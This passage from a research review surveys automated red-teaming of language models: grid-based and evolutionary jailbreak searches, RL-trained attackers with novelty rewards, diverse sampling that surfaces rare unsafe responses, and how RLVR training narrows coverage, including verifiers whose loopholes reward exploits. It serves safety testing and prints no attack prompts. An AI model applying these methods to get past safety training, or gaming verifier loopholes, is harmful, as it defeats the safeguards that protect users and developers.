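The full search had a higher success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B than two simplified versions. One wrote every prompt from scratch, ignoring those already in the grid. The other rewrote each prompt only for its own cell, so no prompts moved between cells. Reusing old prompts therefore helped, and so did moving them between categories. The benefit of moving them agrees with Mouret and Clune's finding that good solutions of one kind often had ancestors of another.

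Samvelyan and colleagues give more exact figures for a separate task, finding trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The grid sorted questions by topic, length and question word. The full method filled 97% of the cells, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% and left gaps mainly among the short questions. The full method's questions also shared less wording with one another.

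Both stripped-down versions still use the grid, though. Neither experiment includes a search that simply maximises harm with the same models and budget, which would be the equivalent of the goal-driven search in the maze experiments. The results show that stepping stones make a grid search more competent, but not that the grid finds flaws a search without one would miss.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, an earlier attack method in which a language model repeatedly refines prompts for one harmful request at a time. They gave both methods the same 100 harmful requests and used the same model to write the prompts. They drew four responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any response was harmful.

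| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Requests with at least one success, by Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Successful prompts, by the benchmark's own classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Requests with at least one success, by the benchmark's own classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Shared wording (self-BLEU) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming found more successes than PAIR, on more requests, with half as many prompts. The size of its lead is uncertain because the two classifiers disagree about most of the successes. The methods also differed in more than variety, since Rainbow Teaming's mutator had extra information in the form of handwritten examples of every attack style. PAIR did better with Mixtral as its attacker model, succeeding on four requests instead of one according to the benchmark's classifier.

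### Several specialised attackers

Later methods changed what the grid stores and how the search uses it. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises Rainbow Teaming for storing only one prompt per cell, which restricts variety, and for judging prompts in pairs, which becomes computationally demanding as the search grows. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a similar grid of risks and styles to attack agents that can use software tools, and stores each prompt with a record of what the agent did.

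Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, went further and used the grid to train the attackers themselves. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. They trained four attackers, all starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each attacker is responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the algorithm tests the attackers and reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it produces most readily. For a prompt x aimed at risk category c and style s, the reward is

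r(c, s, x) = E[ p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · h(x, y) ]

where y is the target's response, h(x, y) is the harm score from 0 to 1, and the other two terms are the probabilities that the response belongs to category c and the prompt to style s. E stands for the average over possible responses. Because the terms multiply, a harmful response in the wrong category earns very little. An attacker therefore can't earn a high reward by using its best trick everywhere, as Rainbow Teaming's search did when it had no similarity filter.

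The next table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| One attacker trained only for harm | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One attacker trained to vary its prompts | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four specialised attackers | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rainbow Teaming, which started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers learned from a set that PAIR had already improved. Still, its low figures are a useful check on its labels. Rainbow Teaming gives each prompt the label of the cell it was meant for, so it fills its own grid almost automatically. In this comparison, separate models assigned the labels after reading the prompts and responses.

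Wang and colleagues count a cell as filled if any prompt has the right labels, even when the target's response is harmless. They also report the total harm score across the grid. Dividing this by the number of filled cells gives averages on the three targets of about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for the four specialised attackers, and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the single attacker trained to vary its prompts. The specialists covered more kinds of attack, but their attacks were about as harmful on average as the single attacker's.

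Much of the breadth seems to come from telling an attacker which cell to aim for. Before any reinforcement learning, a single attacker that learned from labelled examples filled 75% to 83% of the cells, while one that learned from the same examples without labels filled 60% to 73%. The number of attackers mattered less. On Gemma 2 9B, two attackers filled 96% of the cells, and four and eight each filled 98%, although the total harm score was highest with eight. For a developer with a small budget, better instructions may therefore be a cheaper way to increase variety than more attackers.

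One concern is that the same grid was used to reward the attackers and to test them. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the attack styles with a model that had played no part in training, the specialised attackers kept their lead in total harm score. This makes it unlikely that the attackers had just learned one judge's quirks. It doesn't show that they would lead on a different grid, which Wang and colleagues left to future work.

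### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searches over attack plans instead of prompt wording. Each candidate plan specifies a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text and a persona, and a program assembles the prompt from these parts. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. Mitra ran the search on each of four models, with 30 candidates for up to 30 generations.

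The models had different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical and multi-turn framings with encoded text, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to direct requests and multi-turn framings with encoded text. A small coding model with no dedicated safety training was vulnerable to all six strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous answers to everything, so all candidates scored the same and there was no basis for selecting among them.

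These profiles are only suggestive. The judge checked for stock refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses, and every attack contained the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and stopped reaching new ones after about 20 generations. The empty cells are hard to interpret because the program builds prompts from templates and may be unable to produce some combinations of strategy and length.

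Measured success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In a later paper, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) searched a grid of strategies, encodings and harm categories for weaknesses in four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version of the paper counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69%. The revised version also requires the response to be harmful, which lowers the rates to 12% to 34%.

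The three runs on each model also differed widely. Against Gemma 2, the success rates of the cybercrime prompts in the grid were 11%, 50% and 81%. For each model, one of the three runs placed no prompts in one of the harm categories. A single run of a search designed for variety can evidently miss much of what the same search finds with a different random start.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) evolves the whole attack program. A coding agent edits the program, runs it, reads the results and keeps the change if the score improves. Success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards varied wording, novelty, and successes across harm categories and targets.

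Gautam and colleagues tested how much freedom the agent needed. They ran three versions of a 30-round search against GPT-4.1, each starting from the same nine attack techniques. The average success rate over the last 13 rounds was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. It was 64% when the agent could also add techniques, and 79% when it could rewrite any part of the program. A wider space of possible attacks thus made the search more successful. However, these rates are for a single model and don't measure how many distinct flaws each version found.

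Strategy evolution also works against recent models. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) turned 47 published attack methods into programs that an agent can revise, combine or add to. With ten queries per request, the system succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of them against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Ma and colleagues' results also support keeping several methods, because the best one changed with the target. The method with the highest average during evolution, 100%, reached only 66% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another averaged 78% during evolution but reached 84% on that model, the best result of any method they tested on it.

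### Failures that the grid leaves out

A grid drawn up in advance can only organise the search around distinctions its designers thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still lists this as the method's first limitation. The grid that turned up the elbow-walking robot combined physical measurements, but Rainbow Teaming's cells are named after harms and attack styles that people already know. The search might find a new trick by chance, but nothing in the method preserves it once a more harmful prompt is found for that cell.

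In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team explains that new capabilities can bring harms that existing benchmarks don't measure. For example, the team began to study persuasion when newer models seemed better at it than older chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teaming may miss important classes of risk, and that the results depend on who the testers are and what instructions they receive.

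Published categories can also become less useful over time. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described defence teams that read the list of known attacks and strengthened the system against them before testing began. Familiar attacks then worked less well, and managers pushed the testers to invent new ones, which left less time to check known weaknesses thoroughly.

The most direct test comes from two longer AutoRISE runs that started from the same nine techniques. Against four models with moderate defences, three of the original techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques stalled at success rates of 1% to 2%. The agent then added two techniques, one that disguises the text of the request and one that fills the prompt with examples, and these produced 97% of the successes. Gautam and colleagues also made a set of 200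 prompts from each run. On GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the set from the easier targets worked only 3% of the time, while the other set worked 12% and 27% of the time, respectively.

A fixed list was therefore good enough for the weaker models and nearly useless for the stronger ones. But the two added techniques were not entirely new. The agent's instructions contained hints about attacking frontier models, and attacks that rely on many examples were already known in 2024. The original list also included encoding tricks and misleading examples, so a coarse grid might have put both additions in existing cells. The grid would then have had the right categories, but a searcher could still have tried a few weak attacks from one of them, seen them fail and wrongly concluded that the model was safe from all attacks of that kind.

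The AutoRISE result also shows that searching without a list does not guarantee variety. Two techniques accounted for nearly all the successes on the stronger models, so the agent concentrated on what worked once it found it.

### Grouping prompts without a grid

A search can also form groups as it runs instead of using fixed categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped similar prompts into *species*, from which the algorithm chooses parents. They compared two measures of similarity. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the other uses a model that predicts whether two prompts imply each other.

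They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. In the *leader* method, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. In the *density* method, a prompt can join through a chain of neighbours, so two prompts in the same species may have little in common. A fifth configuration had no species.

Each configuration had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and was the target. OpenAI's moderation model scored each response by how much it helped with illicit activity. The table gives the medians at the end of the runs.

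| Similarity measure | Grouping | Species | Mean score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The variety of the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every configuration. Having more species did not reliably slow the fall and did not lead to higher scores. The configuration with two species tied for the best score, and in four of its ten runs every grouped prompt belonged to a single species. The score differences between the two ways of grouping are uncertain, because the 95% intervals include zero for both similarity measures.

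The number of species is misleading partly because a species may not correspond to a topic. In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, combining implication with density grouping put 81% of the grouped prompts in species where they were off-topic, compared with 1.7% for embeddings with density grouping.

The two configurations that tied on score also differed in what they found, which a developer could not have seen from the scores alone. Counting only results that scored at least 0.9, the embedding version had 21 species covering 20 topics, while the implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 descended from the same starting prompt.

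Some loss of variety is expected among the 50 highest-scoring prompts, the only ones measured, because successful prompts produce similar descendants. Shelar and Desell also measured variety in the text of the prompts, which may not match the number of distinct weaknesses in the target. They didn't test a fixed grid, so the experiment can't show whether one would have preserved more variety. A grid would at least have reserved a place for the best prompt on each topic, which none of the five configurations did.

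## Reasoning models against their base models: what post-training does to coverage

Evolutionary red teaming loses variety partly because successful prompts produce similar descendants. Reinforcement learning can narrow a language model similarly, but it changes the model itself, so the loss of variety affects everything the model produces afterwards. A base model and the reasoning model trained from it are therefore a useful pair of searchers to compare. They share an architecture and most of their knowledge, but the reasoning model succeeds far more often on a single attempt, and its attempts are less varied.

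The experiments below use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model samples several answers to a problem, a verifier gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer only with the others in its group. The *advantage* of answer i is

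A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Why reinforcement learning concentrates outputs

A model that only has to maximise its expected reward does best by always giving its highest-scoring output, even if others score almost as well. Developers often counter this with a penalty for leaving the starting model. The training objective is then

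Σ_x p(x) r(x) − b · KL(p ‖ p0)

where p0(x) is the starting model's probability of output x, p(x) is the trained model's, r(x) is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty. KL(p ‖ p0), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p0. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states the optimum of this objective, in a 2025 lemma:

p(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with three equally likely outputs, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9.

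| Penalty | Output with reward 1.0 | Each output with reward 0.9 | Entropy | Chance that 20 samples include a given 0.9 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits | over 99% |
| b = 0.1 | 58% | 21% | 1.41 bits | 99% |
| b = 0.02 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.12 bits | 12% |

A weak penalty turns a small difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. If the outputs were three exploits, the model trained at b = 0.02 would score slightly higher on average but usually miss two of them.

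The formula never reduces an output's probability to zero, so in principle enough sampling would still produce all three. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the output's probability, so that common outputs receive less reward. Without a penalty, this makes probability proportional to reward, which in the example gives 36%, 32% and 32%.

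### How training loses rare correct answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula instead predicts that the right answers become more likely overall but keep their relative probabilities, because they all have the same reward. At b = 0.1, if only one answer is right and it starts with a 1% chance, its probability would rise to 99.6%. As *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out, the exact optimum therefore can't explain why trained models lose answers that the base model could find.

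That paper attributes this to small samples. A typical training run draws eight answers per problem, and if the right answer has a 1% chance, all eight are wrong 92.3% of the time. Every reward and every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and can make the right answer even less likely before training has reinforced it.

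This account predicts losses mainly on problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. A test on 3,000 problems matched this prediction. The paper also reports training for reward only on problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts, while penalising any departure from the base model on the rest. Over three runs, this method outperformed ordinary GRPO both on single attempts and at large sampling budgets.

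Chance can also reduce variety, even when every answer earns the same reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples in this setting. Some answers happen to come up more often than others, and training makes them more probable. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, expected entropy falls with each update.

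*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for collapse under a weak penalty. The ideal result would be the starting model with its wrong answers removed, but the network may be unable to represent that distribution. The optimiser then tends toward one the network can represent, such as a model that repeats a few correct outputs. This prediction is qualitative, so a developer can't use it to calculate how strong the penalty needs to be.

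### The crossing between base and trained models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how RLVR affects coverage. For mathematics, it compared RLVR models with their base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested coding and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already had some post-training. Its measure was pass@k, with k up to 128, 256 or 1,024 depending on the benchmark.

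The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 mathematics problems, with 821 others held back for testing.

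| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. But the crossing doesn't always happen. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with three algorithms slightly above the base model and three below it.

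Comparing which problems each model solved measures coverage more directly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those. Among about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other. Together the two models solved 24 coding problems, but with twice as many attempts, and the starting model might have solved another problem with the extra attempts.

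Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample. On two AIME problems, the base model gave a high probability to the answers that the trained model wrote. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's worked answers (*distillation*) beat its base model all along the pass@k curve.

### Lucky guesses

A model that gets hundreds of tries at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. With enough tries, the base model also overtook the trained model in coding, where a guess is unlikely to pass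 a full set of tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disagrees. It reproduces the base model's catch-up using Qwen2.5-32B, then counts a correct answer only if another language model accepts the reasoning. This check removed many of the base model's successes, while the trained model kept high scores even under its strictest version. The two results are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues checked reasoning carefully but covered only a few dozen problems, and the larger check relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge that can make mistakes.

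The objection matters less in a search for loopholes. If the designers meant to reward reasoning, a verifier that accepts a right answer with invalid reasoning has a loophole. Someone testing that verifier would want to see the base model's lucky guesses.

### Problems that training newly solves

Pass@256 can fall even when some problems become newly solvable, because the fall is the net result of gains and losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

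Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems after it has stopped helping. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, which already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't improve this figure, but it can still make the model's outputs less varied. Over the full run, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training signal. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

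Training may also reach new solutions by making each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long solutions are hard because the success probabilities of the individual steps are multiplied together. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A solution that was practically out of reach is now easy to find, even though the model may have learned no new kind of step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the idea that nothing new is learned, at least for arithmetic. It concludes that RLVR improves results by changing the distribution of outputs and leaves the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

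Longer training with safeguards against collapse can keep producing gains. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger one and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They sampled at a high temperature, applied a small penalty for diverging from a reference model, and periodically replaced that reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. They report average gains of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. The scores are pass@1 or average rewards, so we can't tell from them whether coverage at large k rose or fell.

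The clearest report of wider coverage comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated three steps over three rounds:

1. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find out which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never.
2. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them.
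3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but also enough successes to learn from.

Reinforcement learning combined with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore raise coverage, but the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation and doesn't show that the reward alone would have had the same effect. Still, the teacher gave only a small amount of help, which is encouraging for a developer who has a few examples of unusual exploits and wants a model to find more.

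### Causes of entropy collapse and attempts to prevent it

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems under different training settings and identified three influences on entropy.

*Clipping* limits how far an update can push the probability of a token (a word or word fragment). By default, GRPO stops pushing a rewarded token up once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore gain ten percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Raising the limit to 1.28 gave rare tokens more room to rise, and final entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.02. Letting penalised tokens fall further lowered entropy, because it removed rare tokens faster.

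*Off-policy updates* reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often split one batch of answers across several updates. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The average score on mathematics rose by less than one percentage point, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

Narrow training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of the problems with less varied subsets of the same size, and the less varied ones nearly always led to lower entropy. Training on about 600 problems was enough to match the average performance of the full set, so a developer who looked only at average scores might not notice the lower entropy.

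They traced most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens are sampled more often, so they receive more of the rewards and become even more likely. The table gives results for several ways of changing this.

| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, average score | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
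| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Restricted updates on tokens that drive collapse | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| Weight on positive advantages adjusted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

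Several remedies recovered some pass@64 on mathematics with little or no drop in the average score. But almost every trained model already beat the untrained one at 64 attempts, so these runs may not have reached the point where the untrained model overtakes the trained one. Training lowered coverage on the other tasks taken together, and no remedy in the table prevented this. The loss came from instruction following, where pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 70.4% under GRPO with four updates. On coding it rose from 30.2% to 34.6%.

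Entropy is also a poor substitute for coverage. The model with the highest entropy had the worst pass@64 on the other tasks. Adding randomness doesn't restore the particular answers that training has made rare. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Liu and colleagues found that a higher temperature during training only delayed collapse.

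Some of the fall in entropy is harmless, too. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts:

H = h(a) + a · H_right + (1 − a) · H_wrong

where a is the share of right answers, h(a) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be right, and H_right and H_wrong are the entropies within the two groups. Wrong answers usually vary more. If right answers had an entropy of 100 bits and wrong ones 300, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would lower the total from about 261 bits to 141 without any loss of variety among right answers. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the distribution of right answers only. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this preserved variety among right answers while holding accuracy back less than the usual penalty did. The same distinction applies to a search for exploits, in which a wide range of failed attempts is worth little by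 itself.

### What sampling can recover without retraining

After safety training, harmful responses can still have a low but nonzero probability, and sampling can sometimes produce them. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) searches a model's possible responses to each harmful request without changing the request. The method first generates 1,024 short beginnings of responses. It then selects a smaller set, balancing how likely each text is under the model against how much the texts differ in meaning. It extends these and selects again until 16 or 64 remain, which it completes. This uses little compute on the many near-identical refusals that a well-trained model would otherwise write out in full.

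They tested four models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The figures below are averages, and a request counts as a success if at least one response was unsafe.

| Responses completed | Plain sampling | Diverse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

In timing tests on two of the models, 64 diverse responses took 8% to 29% as long to produce as 1,024 ordinary ones and revealed failures on nearly as many requests. The method selects without a judge, so a judge's blind spots don't affect the search.

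Hajra and colleagues also compared sampling with methods that search for better prompts. On one model and benchmark, sampling 16 responses to the unaltered request succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 29% for PAIR. But PAIR sampled only one response per prompt, so this comparison has the same problem that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

Training on more varied unsafe responses seemed to make the model safer. Training against the unsafe responses from plain sampling cut its failure rate from 75% to 36%, and training against those from diverse sampling cut it to 24%. However, diverse sampling generally found more unsafe responses per request, as well as more varied ones, so quantity may explain part of the gain. The experiment measures variety by comparing the wording and meaning of responses, so it doesn't count distinct flaws.

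Sampling has trouble finding very rare failures. On Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 ordinary responses succeeded on only 56% of requests from one benchmark, and 64 diverse responses succeeded on 43%. Adding a short fixed phrase to each request raised the rate for 64 responses to 100% with diverse sampling and 99% with ordinary sampling. The phrase helped more than diverse sampling did, and once it was added, diverse sampling made almost no difference.

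### From solved problems to exploits

Apart from the sampling study, nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters. It would carry over to exploits only if the base model is likely enough to produce the exploits the trained model misses that they turn up in a practical number of attempts. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 256 attempts will find it about 0.03% of the time. Many exploits also require an agent to read files, run code and react to errors over many steps. A base model may fail at one of those steps even if it can produce the central idea, so the trained model's greater reliability could easily outweigh its narrower range on these exploits.

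The searcher also needs many attempts and a quick way to recognise success. In mathematics the verifier provides this, but a verifier with a loophole gives exploits and honest solutions the same full marks. Someone then has to tell the two apart, possibly in hundreds of outputs per task. If the searcher can make only a few attempts, the left end of the pass@k curve matters most, and trained models lead there.

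Pass@k could also understate the loss. It counts a problem as solved whether the model knows ten methods or one, so training could remove nine of ten exploits from a model's outputs without changing its pass@k. An experiment on exploits would have to count them separately and control for willingness. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it might find more exploits than its post-trained version only because it is more willing to try them.

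## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A model trained to write attacks usually earns a reward when a classifier scores the target's answer as harmful. As with the reasoning models in the previous section, training only for success pushes the attacker toward repeating whatever works. Researchers noticed this in the first such experiments and have since tried several remedies.

### The first trained attackers

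*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways to get a language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A smaller model classified the replies.

1. In the *zero-shot* version, they prompted the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million.
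2. In the *few-shot* version, they added five of these questions to the prompt, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies.
3. In the *supervised* version, they fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
4. In the *reinforcement learning* version, they started from the supervised attacker and rewarded it for offensive replies, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

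The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies only 3.7% of the time, but there were enough questions to produce 18,444 such replies. The few-shot attacker succeeded more often with about the same variety, and the supervised attacker had about the same success rate as the few-shot one but less variety. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded more than 40% of the time under the weakest of three penalties, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because its training had converged on one kind of hypothetical question.

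At that rate, the trained attacker would need about 46,000 questions to match the zero-shot attacker's 18,444 offensive replies. Someone who wants many failures could get them with far fewer questions, but most of those failures would come from the same pattern.

A stronger penalty made the trained attacker's questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. Among the zero-shot, few-shot, trained and human attackers, none beat another on both success and variety. Perez and colleagues therefore saw a use for several of them, the varied ones for coverage and the more successful ones for simulating determined adversaries. About 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% for the zero-shot attacker and at most 19% for the trained ones, so the humans and the models probably found somewhat different failures.

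### Rewarding novelty

A stronger penalty keeps the attacker close to a model that isn't especially good at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead reward the attacker for prompts unlike those it has already written. Their reward for a prompt x with response y is, in simplified form,

r = harm(y) − b · KL − w₀ log p(x) + w₁ N_words(x) + w₂ N_meaning(x)

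The KL term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and −log p(x) rewards improbable prompts, which raises entropy. The last two terms measure how little x overlaps with earlier prompts in wording and in meaning. To compare meanings, the method turns each prompt into an embedding and calculates the *cosine similarity* of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

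Unlike the other terms, the novelty terms need a record of past prompts. An entropy bonus depends only on how likely the attacker is to write a prompt now, so a prompt it has sent many times can still earn the bonus. In experiments with GPT-2 as both attacker and target, the entropy bonus alone added only a little variety in meaning and none in wording. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 helped more, but much less than the novelty rewards did. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but made attacks less successful. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's responses, but the attacks remained repetitive.

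Novelty rewards did not lower success in these experiments. On two models trained to follow instructions, the attacker rewarded for novelty even found more effective prompts than the other attackers, probably because it explored more. This resembles the maze experiments, in which ignoring the goal helped robots reach it.

The attacker, which had only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that drew responses from Llama 2-chat 7B that the classifier labeled toxic. Some of the published examples are unconvincing. In one, the target denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives this a 51% chance of being toxic. Some of the 196 prompts probably reveal flaws in the classifier rather than the target.

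*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified a weakness in averaging similarity over everything the attacker has written. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds a new one with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. After it repeats that prompt 100 times, the average similarity of the next copy is still only 0.11, so the attacker can keep earning nearly the full novelty reward. DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours, as novelty search does. With ten neighbours, the average similarity would reach 1 after ten copies.

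DiveR-CT also requires the attacker to keep its average harm score above a threshold rather than maximise it. Beyond that threshold, the attacker gains only from novelty. Zhao and colleagues argue that classifier scores of 0.83 and 0.96 are a poor guide to which response is worse, so maximising the score reduces variety and encourages the attacker to exploit the classifier. The algorithm raises the weight on harm when the average falls below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. They report more variety than the curiosity method at several matched success rates. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the curiosity method's fixed weights caused its success rate to drop sharply, while DiveR-CT avoided this by adjusting its weights. The threshold applies only to the average, though, so an attacker could meet it with a mixture of very harmful and harmless results.

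### Choosing goals separately from attacks

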